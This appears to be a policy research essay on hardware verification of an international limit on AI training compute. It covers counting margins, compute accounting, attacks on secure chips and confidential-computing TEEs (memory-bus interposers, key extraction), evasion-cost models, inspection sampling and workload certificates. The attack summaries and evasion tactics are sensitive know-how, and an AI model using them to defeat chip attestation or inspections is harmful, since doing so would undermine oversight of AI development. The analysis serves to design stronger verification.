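No measurement will be exact, so the treaty has to state how much error it permits. If the count for a single run is 1.03 × 10^25 and the limit is 10^25, the developer may have broken the rule, or the chips may have repeated some calculations after a failure. If both states agree that the counts are accurate to within 5%, they could treat only a reading above 1.05 × 10^25 as a breach, which favours the Prover. Or they could require the Prover to keep its readings below 9.5 × 10^24, which favours the Verifier.

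The states could also avoid counting operations by assuming that every chip always runs at peak speed. They would then need to record only chip time and number format. But a 10,000-chip run would reach the limit after 12 days instead of 29, so honest developers would lose about 60% of the training they were promised.

The larger problem is work that nobody can explain. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its chips' activities, lets the Verifier check the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In the illustrative case, 1% of chip-hours would be enough for a dozen forbidden runs a year. To leave too little for even one, the states would have to set the limit on unexplained chip-hours below 0.08%. If they settled accounts every 90 days, the equivalent limit would be 0.3%, but any unexplained time would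 have to carry over, because a run can continue from one period into the next. The states could allow more unexplained time if the Verifier had good evidence that the chips concerned were not linked in a way that would let them train together.

Ordinary hardware failures make 0.08% hard to meet. Meta recorded 419 of them in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman. At that rate, a million chips would have about 470 failures a day. If each failure put one chip out of action for two days, more than 900 chips would be silent at any moment, which exceeds the 800 that could complete a forbidden run in a year. The states must either investigate many of these failures or accept a larger margin and a greater chance of missing a violation.

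## What a state laboratory can do to a secure chip, and what it costs

In the illustrative case, most of the evidence would come from accelerators in the Prover's own buildings, and the Prover can take any of them to a laboratory. To hide a year-long forbidden run, the Prover needs false statements from about 800 of its million chips.

The cost depends on what a successful attack yields. Some attacks give the attacker control of only one device and must be repeated on the next. Others copy one chip's secret key, so the attacker can forge its attestations while the real chip does something else. The worst result for the Verifier is a *class break*, an attack that, once developed, works on every device of a type. A Prover with a class break could lie about 800 chips for little more than the cost of lying about one.

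### Four kinds of physical attack

An attacker may be able to work out a chip's secret key without touching its circuits. The chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, so recording enough of these signals while the chip uses the key may reveal it. This is called a side-channel attack. Ansari thinks such attacks on small signature and encryption circuits can be done with commercially available tools. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that newer versions use machine learning to defeat established defences. A successful attack usually yields one key, but if the designer gave many chips the same key, it compromises all of them, which is called a class break.

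Glitching means disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake. A brief change in supply voltage or a pulse of laser light can corrupt a calculation. *Part II* of the study of secure processors mentioned earlier (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that an error during secure boot can make a chip without glitching protection accept software that nobody approved. It cites a low-budget laser attack on the RP2350, a small microcontroller. The attacker has to disturb each device separately, but a method that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same design.

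An attacker can also target the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its separate memory chips, by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, that can observe the traffic. This leaves the processor intact. The attacker needs physical access and usually control of the server's system software, and a data-centre operator has both.

The most demanding attacks require opening the chip's package. Attackers can then image the circuits with an electron microscope, read signals from individual wires with fine probes, and cut or add connections with a focused ion beam. They will probably ruin some chips while learning where to look. A successful attack yields only one key or one altered device, but the images also show the design shared by every chip of that type and might reveal a flaw that a cheaper method can exploit.

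| Attack | Equipment and skill | Chips lost | Usual result | Published time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Commercial measuring tools, trained specialist | Few or none | One key | No figure from Ansari or O’Gara and colleagues |
| Glitching | Voltage or laser equipment, trained specialist | Some, mainly during development | One device, or a class break if the design is at fault | No figure from Ansari or O’Gara and colleagues |
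| Memory bus | Second-hand electronics, skilled hobbyist | Few or none | One key, or the data in one machine | $50 to $1,000 in equipment, and 45 minutes for one key |
| Opening the package | Electron microscope, ion beam, specialist team | Probably many at first | One key or one device, plus knowledge of the design | No figure from Ansari or O’Gara and colleagues |

The Prover could lose many chips to failed attempts without attracting notice. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, it would ruin 800 accelerators to get 800 altered ones, or about two a day over a year. Those losses would not stand out among the roughly 470 failures a day expected from a million chips. To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to examine the failed chips themselves.

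### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

The best-documented recent breaks concern *confidential computing*, which hides cloud customers' data from the machine's operator. The processor runs the customer's program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts the program's memory, and attests to what is running there. Intel has two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP.

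*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus reveal which parts of memory a protected program uses, even though its data stay encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for an equipment cost of around $170,000, and notes that organisations using TEEs often argued that physical attacks required costly equipment in a carefully controlled laboratory.

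Much cheaper attacks followed. In late 2024, researchers broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, according to SecurityWeek. In 2025 the same team presented Battering RAM, which defeated both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, where much of the work took place, puts the cost of the custom-built module at less than 50 euros. A separate group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which extracted a key that Intel machines use for attestation. The group built its interposer from second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The extraction took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

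| Attack | Disclosed | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD TEEs | $10 | Potential access to protected data |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $50 | Protected data extracted |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on an AMD machine |

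WireTap and Battering RAM worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and say that computer hobbyists could do the same.

The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same output, so an observer who can't decrypt the output can still see when it repeats. By matching repeats to known values, Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel used weaker encryption on servers so that it could protect up to 1 TB.

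The attacked machines had the status "UpToDate", so they passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and a remote customer would have seen nothing wrong. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a statement about any software on any processor, even if no TEE was protecting it.

Whether such a theft is a class break depends partly on how the Verifier checks signatures. If it accepts any genuine Intel key, the Prover can use one stolen key to sign for any number of machines. If the Verifier keeps a register that ties each key to one machine, the Prover can use a stolen key only to impersonate that machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest a similar list of approved processors. The illustrative case assumes a register, so the Prover would need about 800 keys. At WireTap's speed, one set of equipment could extract them in 25 days of continuous work. This estimate assumes that accelerator keys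 are as vulnerable as the Intel keys were, which the 2025 attacks did not establish.

A secret shared by many machines is far more dangerous than one unique to each machine. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, whose validating machines all share one master key. By breaking into one machine, they got the master key and could read the whole network's confidential data. A verification system that put the same secret in every accelerator would have the same weakness.

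### What the attacks meant for Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia GPUs can attest too, but their protection also depends on the server's main processor. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, a TEE on that processor verifies the H100's attestation. Chuang and colleagues used their forged Intel attestation to present the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

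A cheating Prover would want something close to this attack, because the Verifier would receive a valid signature from a genuine GPU and draw the wrong conclusion about which machine did the work and what software it was running. The attack falsifies at least two of the seven quantities that a FLOP limit needs, identity and software state, without tampering with the GPU's root of trust.

Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting a key from a GPU. A data-centre GPU's memory would be harder to intercept in this way, because it is inside the same package as the processor and not on a plug-in module. But a secure GPU is of limited use if the Verifier must trust a vulnerable processor next to it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories from hostile states. According to it, Nvidia's later Blackwell generation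 still depends on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, and the commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

### How Intel and AMD answered

Intel (2025) acknowledged that TEE.fail affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but said that these products are still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update to the processor's internal code cannot change the memory encryption. The affected processors will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

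The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. A large cloud provider guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to tamper with its own servers. After the disclosure, some organisations that use TEEs began to require evidence that the hardware was in a trusted cloud facility.

This remedy fails between rivals because the Prover owns the facility. Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace insecure AI chips if they want to rely on security features inside the chips. Some of the external equipment that Baker and colleagues propose could be fitted to existing chips.

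### The longer record of security chips

Intel's SGX had been broken several times before anyone attacked its memory bus. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe among the earlier breaks and calls the history cautionary. Those attacks relied on software, so the attacker did not need to open the server. They show how hard it is to protect a secret inside a large, fast processor that also runs untrusted programs.

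Small devices built only to guard secret keys have a better public record. Banks and other institutions use these devices, called cryptographic coprocessors, which hold the keys inside a housing that reacts to intrusion. The highest rating for their physical defences under the American FIPS 140 standard is level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor.

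The lack of a publicly known break is only weak evidence that these devices would survive a state attack. The makers publish little about their tamper defences, which makes independent testing harder. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current secure enclosures (sealed housings, discussed in a later section), but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

It is also uncertain how much of this record applies to AI accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much hardware-security research has studied smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, performs billions of steps each second and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Nobody has tested existing tamper protections extensively on such chips. Their complexity and tiny features make it harder for an attacker to find the right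 circuit and for an inspector to find a hardware Trojan, a hidden change made to the circuit during design or manufacture.

### Why state capability is only partly known

The equipment for opening and altering chips is in ordinary commercial use. Engineers in semiconductor companies' failure-analysis laboratories use it to image and modify a chip's circuits to find out why the chip doesn't work. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers can use the same methods, and that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. Any state with an advanced chip industry already has the machines and people who know how to use them.

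It is much harder to know how well an intelligence service can use them. An agency that can extract keys from a rival's equipment would lose that ability if it published the method and the rival fixed the flaw. Governments keep their defences secret too. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government hardware-security projects more advanced than anything on the market, but the Verifier cannot base its plans on rumours.

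The Prover would also have help that academic researchers lack. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how an Intel processor arranges its memory. A Prover whose own industry designed the accelerator could ask the designers for the circuit drawings, and could practise on as many chips as it liked. A published attack would therefore be no harder for a colluding state than it was for outsiders, at least where the same attack applies. If the manufacturer had kept copies of the keys, the state would not need a laboratory.

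### Which costs are measured

The equipment costs of the 2025 attacks and the 45 minutes for WireTap are measured figures, because researchers built the devices and used them on real processors. But they leave out salaries, failed attempts and the research needed to develop each attack, so they are closer to what it takes to repeat an attack than to invent one.

The fall from about $170,000 to under $1,000 also shows how quickly a published cost can become obsolete. The older figure may have been accurate for that equipment, but a treaty based on it would have overstated the minimum equipment cost by a factor of at least 170.

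Estimates of what states can do are expert judgements. To plan the protection of AI laboratories, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These figures are not measurements of any agency. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably break the best enclosures, but they do not estimate the cost.

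### Do Ansari's three attacker tiers hold up?

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their resources. The first tier is commercial actors, such as companies avoiding licence costs, which would mostly attack software and look for flaws in the rules. The second is well-resourced non-state groups, which could also use side channels and glitching on selected targets. States are in the third tier because they can open chips, edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole designs.

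Ansari concludes from this that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers and a state's attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The argument assumes that a state cannot alter chips at scale, because editing or probing thousands of them one at a time would be "economically implausible". Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat.

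Evidence from 2025 contradicts the boundary between the first two tiers. Chuang and colleagues showed that a physical attack can succeed on a hobbyist's budget, whereas Ansari expects commercial actors to attack mainly through software. An AI company with its own data centre has skilled technicians, unlimited access to the machines and more money than a hobbyist. If the company colludes with the Prover's government, it can also use the state's laboratory, and the tiers merge.

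Ansari's claim about scale is plausible for very large numbers of chips but less convincing for the illustrative case. A Prover willing to spend $1 billion could spend $1.25 million on each of 800 chips, many times what an accelerator costs. With 10,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in 29 days, it could still spend $100,000 on each. Ansari gives no cost for editing a circuit, so we cannot check whether these sums would be enough.

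Industrial-scale modification also has a precedent. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres. Taking cards apart and rebuilding them is far simpler than editing circuits inside a chip, but the example shows that businesses will set up a production line to modify AI hardware when the profit is large enough.

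Ansari's conclusion about evidence holds up better than the economic argument because it doesn't depend on a precise cost. Altering 800 chips takes people, space and time, and an inspector might find any of them. But this deters only a state that cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish *covertly adversarial* settings, where attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from *openly adversarial* ones, where they don't mind discovery. A state preparing to abandon the treaty would be in the second group, and its rival would learn from tamper evidence only what the state was about to announce anyway.

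Tamper evidence must cover the whole server, not just the accelerator, to catch an attack that uses a memory-bus interposer. The interposer fits between the main processor and its memory, so someone could remove it before an inspection and leave the accelerator unchanged.

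## Deciding how hard the hardware must be to break

No accelerator will withstand every attack by a state laboratory, so the two states have to agree on how much resistance is enough. They can start by estimating what it would cost the Prover to alter enough chips for a forbidden run:

cost of evasion = F + n·c

F is the cost of developing the attack, c is the cost of carrying it out on each chip, and n is the number of chips needed. Suppose F is $50 million, c is $20,000, and the Prover wants 10,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 29 days. The total is $50 million + 10,000 × $20,000 = $250 million. After a class break, c is close to zero and the total falls to about $50 million.

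These inputs are illustrative, because there are no reliable public figures for F or c when a state attacks a modern accelerator. The table uses the same inputs and assumes that an accelerator costs $30,000.

| Chips altered | Time to finish the run | Cost at $20,000 per chip | Cost after a class break | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 year | $66 million | About $50 million | $24 million |
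| 10,000 | 29 days | $250 million | About $50 million | $300 million |
| 100,000 | 3 days | $2.05 billion | About $50 million | $3 billion |

A class break saves the most money for a Prover in a hurry. A Prover that can wait a year saves only $16 million by using one, because most of its spending goes on developing the attack. The requirement for c should therefore be based on the slowest run that the treaty has to prevent. To make evasion cost $1 billion, c would have to be $95,000 if the Prover needs 10,000 chips, but about $1.2 million if it needs only 800.

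The price of the chips matters because the Prover could leave the declared chips alone and acquire undeclared ones instead. In this example, 800 hidden chips would cost less than altering 800 declared ones, though the Prover would also have to hide the building and the purchases. Once hidden chips are the cheaper option, making the declared chips even harder to break adds little, and the Verifier would do better to spend the money looking for hidden ones.

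### What this demands of a design

The design must keep c high even after the Prover has paid for F. Every chip therefore needs its own secret key, so that extracting one key doesn't help with the next chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest either a stored private key or a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. They warn that basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary.

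No secret should be common to many chips either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) goes further, proposing a main design that stores no secret on the chip. The chip holds only a public key, which it uses to check the licences that allow it to keep running. This works for an off-switch because the chip only has to check signatures, but for attestation it has to produce them, so it needs a secret of its own. The off-switch also depends on the licence issuer keeping its private key secret, since a thief who had it could license every chip. Petrie proposes using a different issuing key for each batch of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to use each key.

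Remote attacks are the most dangerous, because repeating them on another chip takes almost no effort. A flaw in the chip's built-in software, for example, might let the Prover alter a million chips over a network. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) ask for security against non-invasive attacks, because these could scale, but only for resistance to invasive ones.

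A designer can also raise c by requiring an attacker to make many successful edits to each chip. Petrie proposes up to 10,000 small security circuits per accelerator, which would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Each controls a simple but essential operation, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Suppose that takes 5,000 separate edits and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. All 5,000 would succeed on only 0.7% of chips, so the attacker would use up about 150 chips, costing $4.5 million at $30,000 each, to get one that worked.

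The calculation fails if all the circuits share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. Ansari also doubts that the proposed 40,000 transistors per circuit leave enough room for protection against side channels and glitching. The design is meant mainly to resist a secret $1 billion project outside government, and Petrie treats resisting a state as the more ambitious case.

The treaty cannot simply require an existing certificate, because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the current version of the FIPS 140 standard did not explicitly consider states as attackers. The two states could instead pay independent teams to break sample chips. If a team succeeds for $20,000 per chip, c is no higher than that. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about c, because the Prover's laboratory may be better than the team's.

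### Why a high price may not deter a state

Whether $250 million is a lot depends on who is paying. It is more than half of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 for the whole agency that enforces US export controls, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). But it is a quarter of the $1 billion budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume for a single state operation against an AI laboratory. A state with its own chip industry already has many of the engineers and microscopes, so its extra spending could be well below the calculated total.

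The benefit of breaking the hardware has no obvious upper bound. A government that believes a forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage may consider even $10 billion cheap. A high cost can still deter companies, and it can lead a state to evade the limits another way, but it is unlikely to stop a determined state by itself.

Petrie and Aarne accept that security need not be absolute, provided that circumvention costs more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfectly verified agreement that still made secret violations more costly. It is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. A better argument is that a state has more to lose than money. If p is the probability of being caught and L is the loss that would follow, the expected cost of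 evasion becomes:

F + n·c + p·L

If L is equivalent to $20 billion, a 95% chance of detection adds $19 billion, far more than any plausible improvement in the chip's defences could.

### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware combined with inspection. The main argument for this standard is that if an attack leaves traces, the Prover cannot alter thousands of chips without a high risk of discovery.

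Tamper-evident hardware is appropriate against a covert adversary, which is how *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) models rival states. Against an openly adversarial state, the chip would have to disable itself before the attack succeeded. Scher and Thiergart describe tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough if the hardware only verifies limits and does not enforce them. They expect it to be quicker to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A self-destruct mechanism could also go off by accident, and each state would worry that its rival had found a way to trigger it.

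One of the argument's two weak points is that the Prover may be able to repair the traces or avoid leaving any. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. That is plausible for attacks that open the package, but much less so for side channels or the removable interposers of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people have defeated some Cold War seals, though they think it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

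The other weak point is that detection deters only if punishment follows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) assumes that retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors can detect. But if the Prover expects its rival to do nothing, L is zero and even certain detection gives the Prover no extra reason not to attack. The Prover might also blame a damaged seal on careless maintenance, and the rival might hesitate to end a treaty over a few suspicious chips.

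### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier doesn't need to inspect every chip. Suppose that n of the Prover's N chips are altered, and that a test finds an alteration with probability s. If an inspector picks one chip at random:

- The chance that it is altered is n/N.
- The chance that it is altered and the test finds this is s·n/N.
- The chance that the inspection finds nothing is 1 − s·n/N.

If the Verifier inspects m chips, the chance that every inspection finds nothing is (1 − s·n/N)^m. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

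1 − (1 − s·n/N)^m

With 10,000 altered chips out of a million, n/N is 1%. If s is 0.5, each inspection has a 0.5% chance of finding an alteration, and 598 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Altered chips out of a million | Chance that the test finds an alteration | Inspections for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 598 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
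| 800 | 50% | 7,488 |
| 800 | 10% | About 37,400 |

These numbers are manageable. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 7,488 inspections would take about eight people, although detailed imaging of the circuits would be far slower. More inspections are needed if the altered chips are part of a larger stock. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a violation that uses 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion would require 580,000 examinations a year.

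If the Verifier spreads 598 inspections evenly over a year, only about 48 of them fall within a 29-day run, which gives it a 21% chance of detecting the run before it ends. Later inspections may still find the traces, but by then the Prover has its model. To have a 95% chance of catching the run in progress, the Verifier would need about 21 inspections a day.

False alarms also accumulate. If the test wrongly flags one sound chip in 1,000, then 598 inspections of an honest Prover have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The states therefore need a slower, more reliable second test before they accuse anyone.

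The most questionable assumption is that s applies separately to each chip. A test with s = 0.5 might detect half of all alterations regardless of method, or it might detect every alteration made by half of the possible methods and none made by the others. In the second case, inspecting more chips never raises the chance of detection above 50%, because the test never catches a Prover that happens to use an undetectable method. A Prover that can practise against the test will look for such a method. Using several different tests is therefore better than repeating one test on more chips.

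### How a Prover might defeat the sample

The formula also assumes that the Verifier chooses at random from all the chips and that the Prover can't predict the choice. *SciCheck* (2026) reports an experiment with the same mathematics, in which a verifier checked ten randomly drawn segments from each record of a training run. When a tenth of the record was false, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the forgeries would pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. In the 49% case, 22 of 45 forgeries passed, and in 21 of those the draw missed every false segment. When half of the record was false, no forgeries passed.

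A Prover could make the sample unrepresentative by learning in advance which chips will be chosen and keeping the altered ones out of reach, or by reporting altered chips as broken among the hundreds of genuine failures a day. The Verifier should therefore treat a chosen chip that the Prover cannot produce as a possible violation instead of just drawing another.

The Prover might also present the wrong hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced smuggled servers with non-working replicas carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspecting more replicas would not have helped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, examine labels for tampering and verify the identity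 of the people showing them round.

Another method is to spread the run over several companies. If the Verifier audits only one of them, it sees a small share of the altered chips. Shavit proposes sampling from all the owners as if they were one, which in the illustrative case means drawing from the state's whole register.

### When one broken device is enough

All of this concerns mass evasion, where the Prover needs hundreds or thousands of altered chips. Someone stealing a model may need only one device that holds a usable copy. With the earlier inputs, this theft would cost $50.02 million, and a class break would save almost nothing.

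Sampling is of little use here. If an inspection detects an altered chip only half the time (s = 0.5), even inspecting all million chips would miss a single altered one half the time, and nobody can recall a model after someone has copied it. Aarne and Petrie place violations of deployment and fine-tuning rules in between, since a few compromised chips would allow some violations but larger violations would require more chips.

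The Prover already has the models on its own chips, so theft becomes a danger when a device holds one state's secrets within the other's reach. An example is a jointly secured computer on which the Verifier checks the Prover's model. Such a device has to erase its keys before an attacker can read them, so tamper evidence is not enough. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. Until then, it would be safer to keep the most valuable models out of any device that the rival can take to a laboratory.

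## Functions the AI chip itself must provide

Strong defences are useful only if the chip produces evidence worth protecting. Suppose the Prover in the illustrative case declares that 10,000 accelerators spent 20 days training one model. The run used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 7 × 10^20 per chip, which is within the limit. To support this declaration, every chip must issue a *workload certificate*, a signed record of the code it ran, the data and model it used, and how much work it did.

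### One training job, step by step

The record begins when the chip powers on and secure boot checks the system software. The chip's maker normally approves that software, but the maker may be colluding with the Prover. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest revoking the maker's key and having the Verifier approve the software. Under a mutual agreement, the states could instead require signatures from both.

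The chip then computes a *hash* of the software, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash, and the Verifier compares it with a reference that the two states produced together. A match is evidence that the chip started with the agreed software, but that software may still have flaws. Linux has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues cite more than 1,000 vulnerabilities found in recent years. They would prefer a system with tens of thousands of lines. The start-up software also computes its own hash, so a malicious version could report the hash of the agreed version instead. To rule this out, inspectors may have to open some chips and examine the memory that holds the first start-up program.

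Next, the Prover loads the job. It declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the chip will hold the training data and the model's weights. The chip hashes the code, the data, and the model before and after training. If the Prover later submits a dataset for checking, the hash shows whether the chip used it. The rival can hold the hashes without learning what is in the files.

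A hash identifies a file but does not show what it is for. The Prover could hide a forbidden model's weights inside output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster so that no dataset enters it. The system software therefore has to examine the job while it runs. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the weights, so a supposed weather simulation that did this would look suspicious. But a Prover that knows the tests can write code to evade them. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised code, models and data as an unsolved problem.

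According to Rice's theorem, no general method can work out from code alone what every program will do. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording operations as they happen instead, which they estimate would produce 10 kilobytes per second on each chip. The 20-day job would generate about 170 terabytes across all its chips, so the chips would have to share the work of checking the records.

At regular intervals, the chip signs a certificate containing the hashes, the operation count, the times and the identities of the chips it worked with. The signature shows which key signed the record, but not whether every machine in the cluster kept a record. The Prover could add chips that lack the recording software and use them for unrecorded work. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips check one another's credentials before working together. Encrypting the connection afterwards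 would stop another machine from taking an approved chip's place.

Each certificate includes a serial number and the hash of the previous certificate. If the Prover deletes certificate 42, certificate 43 will contain the hash of a missing record. The Prover could still discard the newest certificates and claim that the chip stopped working after number 42, so the chip also needs a permanent count that can only go up. It could keep this count by burning a microscopic fuse for each certificate, which would take about 1,800 fuses over five years for daily certificates, or 44,000 for hourly ones. When the Verifier asks for the count, it sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign with the count, so the Prover cannot reuse an old answer.

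The chain cannot reveal work that never received a certificate, so the Verifier has to compare the chip time covered by certificates with the total available. This job accounts for 200,000 of the 3.65 million chip-days that 10,000 chips have in a year. This comparison can still fail if the Prover raises the chips' clock speed to fit more work into the same hours.

Parts of this system exist. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version, and Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a model was trained. These records use keys in the main processor and the GPU, so they depend on the kind of hardware whose security researchers broke in 2025.

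### Keeping the approved software in place

Secure boot checks the software only at start-up. A Prover might start the chip honestly, obtain a certificate, and then restart it with secure boot switched off, an option that much hardware offers. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the approved software stayed in place:

- *Removing the option.* An update could make it impossible to disable secure boot. Manufacturers have tried this before, but some of their versions had exploitable flaws.
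- *Counting unapproved time.* A counter in the hardware could go up on every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved software. It has to be large enough not to wrap round to zero. At two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would wrap round about every two seconds, while a 64-bit one would take nearly 300 years.
- *Asking at random.* The Verifier could send questions at unpredictable times and require an answer too quickly for the Prover to reload the approved software. If the questions came once an hour on average, a ten-minute swap would coincide with one about 15% of the time. A year-long forbidden run would almost certainly be caught, but the chips would need a connection to the outside, which many secure sites prohibit.
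- *Keeping a password in memory.* The Verifier could give the chip a password at start-up that disappears when the power goes off. A chip that can still return it has probably not restarted.

The hardware counter is the most useful of these for a treaty because it measures the whole gap, whereas random questions only sample it. But it requires a new chip, and the Verifier must be confident that the circuit does what its designer claims. The password needs less new hardware, but ordinary faults would also erase it. With about 470 failures a day among a million chips, the Verifier would often have to decide whether a restart had an innocent cause.

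### Three ways to count operations

The certificate also needs a reliable operation count. Ansari compares three designs, which differ greatly in how much new hardware they need and how well they would resist cheating by the chip's owner.

| Design | Added hardware | What it measures | Main weakness if the owner cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Under 40,000 transistors per block; 10,000 blocks take about 0.5% of an H100's area | Whether one chip stays within an allowance | Work might avoid the blocks, which are exposed across the chip |
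| Separate guarantee processor | No transistor count from Petrie and Aarne; about 0.5% of a Blackwell chip's computing power for spot checks | Work that contributed to a model, across many chips | One device to defeat |
| Existing performance counters | Little or none | Operations and data traffic on one chip | The owner might alter the readings through system software |

Petrie proposed these security blocks for an off-switch. Each block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with every operation the block controls. When the allowance is zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail. Most of each block's transistors are used to check the licence's signature.

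This limits how much a chip can compute but not what it computes. If a million chips must never jointly exceed 10^25 FLOP, each can be allowed only 10^19 FLOP, which it would use up in about seven hours. Larger allowances would let honest developers work, but would also let the Prover combine many chips to train a forbidden model. The main version of the block holds no secret, so it cannot sign a report of its count. The Prover might also find calculations that bypass the blocks, so Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure that none can.

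A guarantee processor is a small, separate computer that shares a secure enclosure with the accelerator and monitors it. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed requiring instructions to pass through this processor before the accelerator could run them. Petrie and Aarne develop the idea into an "Interlock", a component on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. Because the Interlock observes this traffic directly, the Verifier needs to trust less of the accelerator's internal design, which is valuable when a rival designed the accelerator.

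The guarantee processor needs a trustworthy source for its count. If it copies the accelerator's counters, anyone who can falsify them can falsify the total. Petrie and Aarne suggest recalculating random samples of the work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so checking the work of one would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. They estimate that encrypting traffic would take more, about 3% of an H100's computing power for its fast links to other chips and 11% for all traffic to and from its memory, although dedicated circuits might reduce this.

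The H100 already has performance counters for operations, instructions, memory use, data traffic and power, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. But engineers designed them for debugging, and system software can access them. Ansari judges them weakest against an adversary and would use them for domestic regulation, where data-centre operators cooperate. Ansari favours the enclosed guarantee processor for international verification.

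That seems the right choice for the illustrative case, because only the guarantee processor is designed to track a model across many chips. But it concentrates the risk, since someone who extracts the processor's key can sign any count. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two produce. This protects against one dishonest manufacturer, but someone who opens the enclosure could attack all three.

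### Adding up the work of many chips

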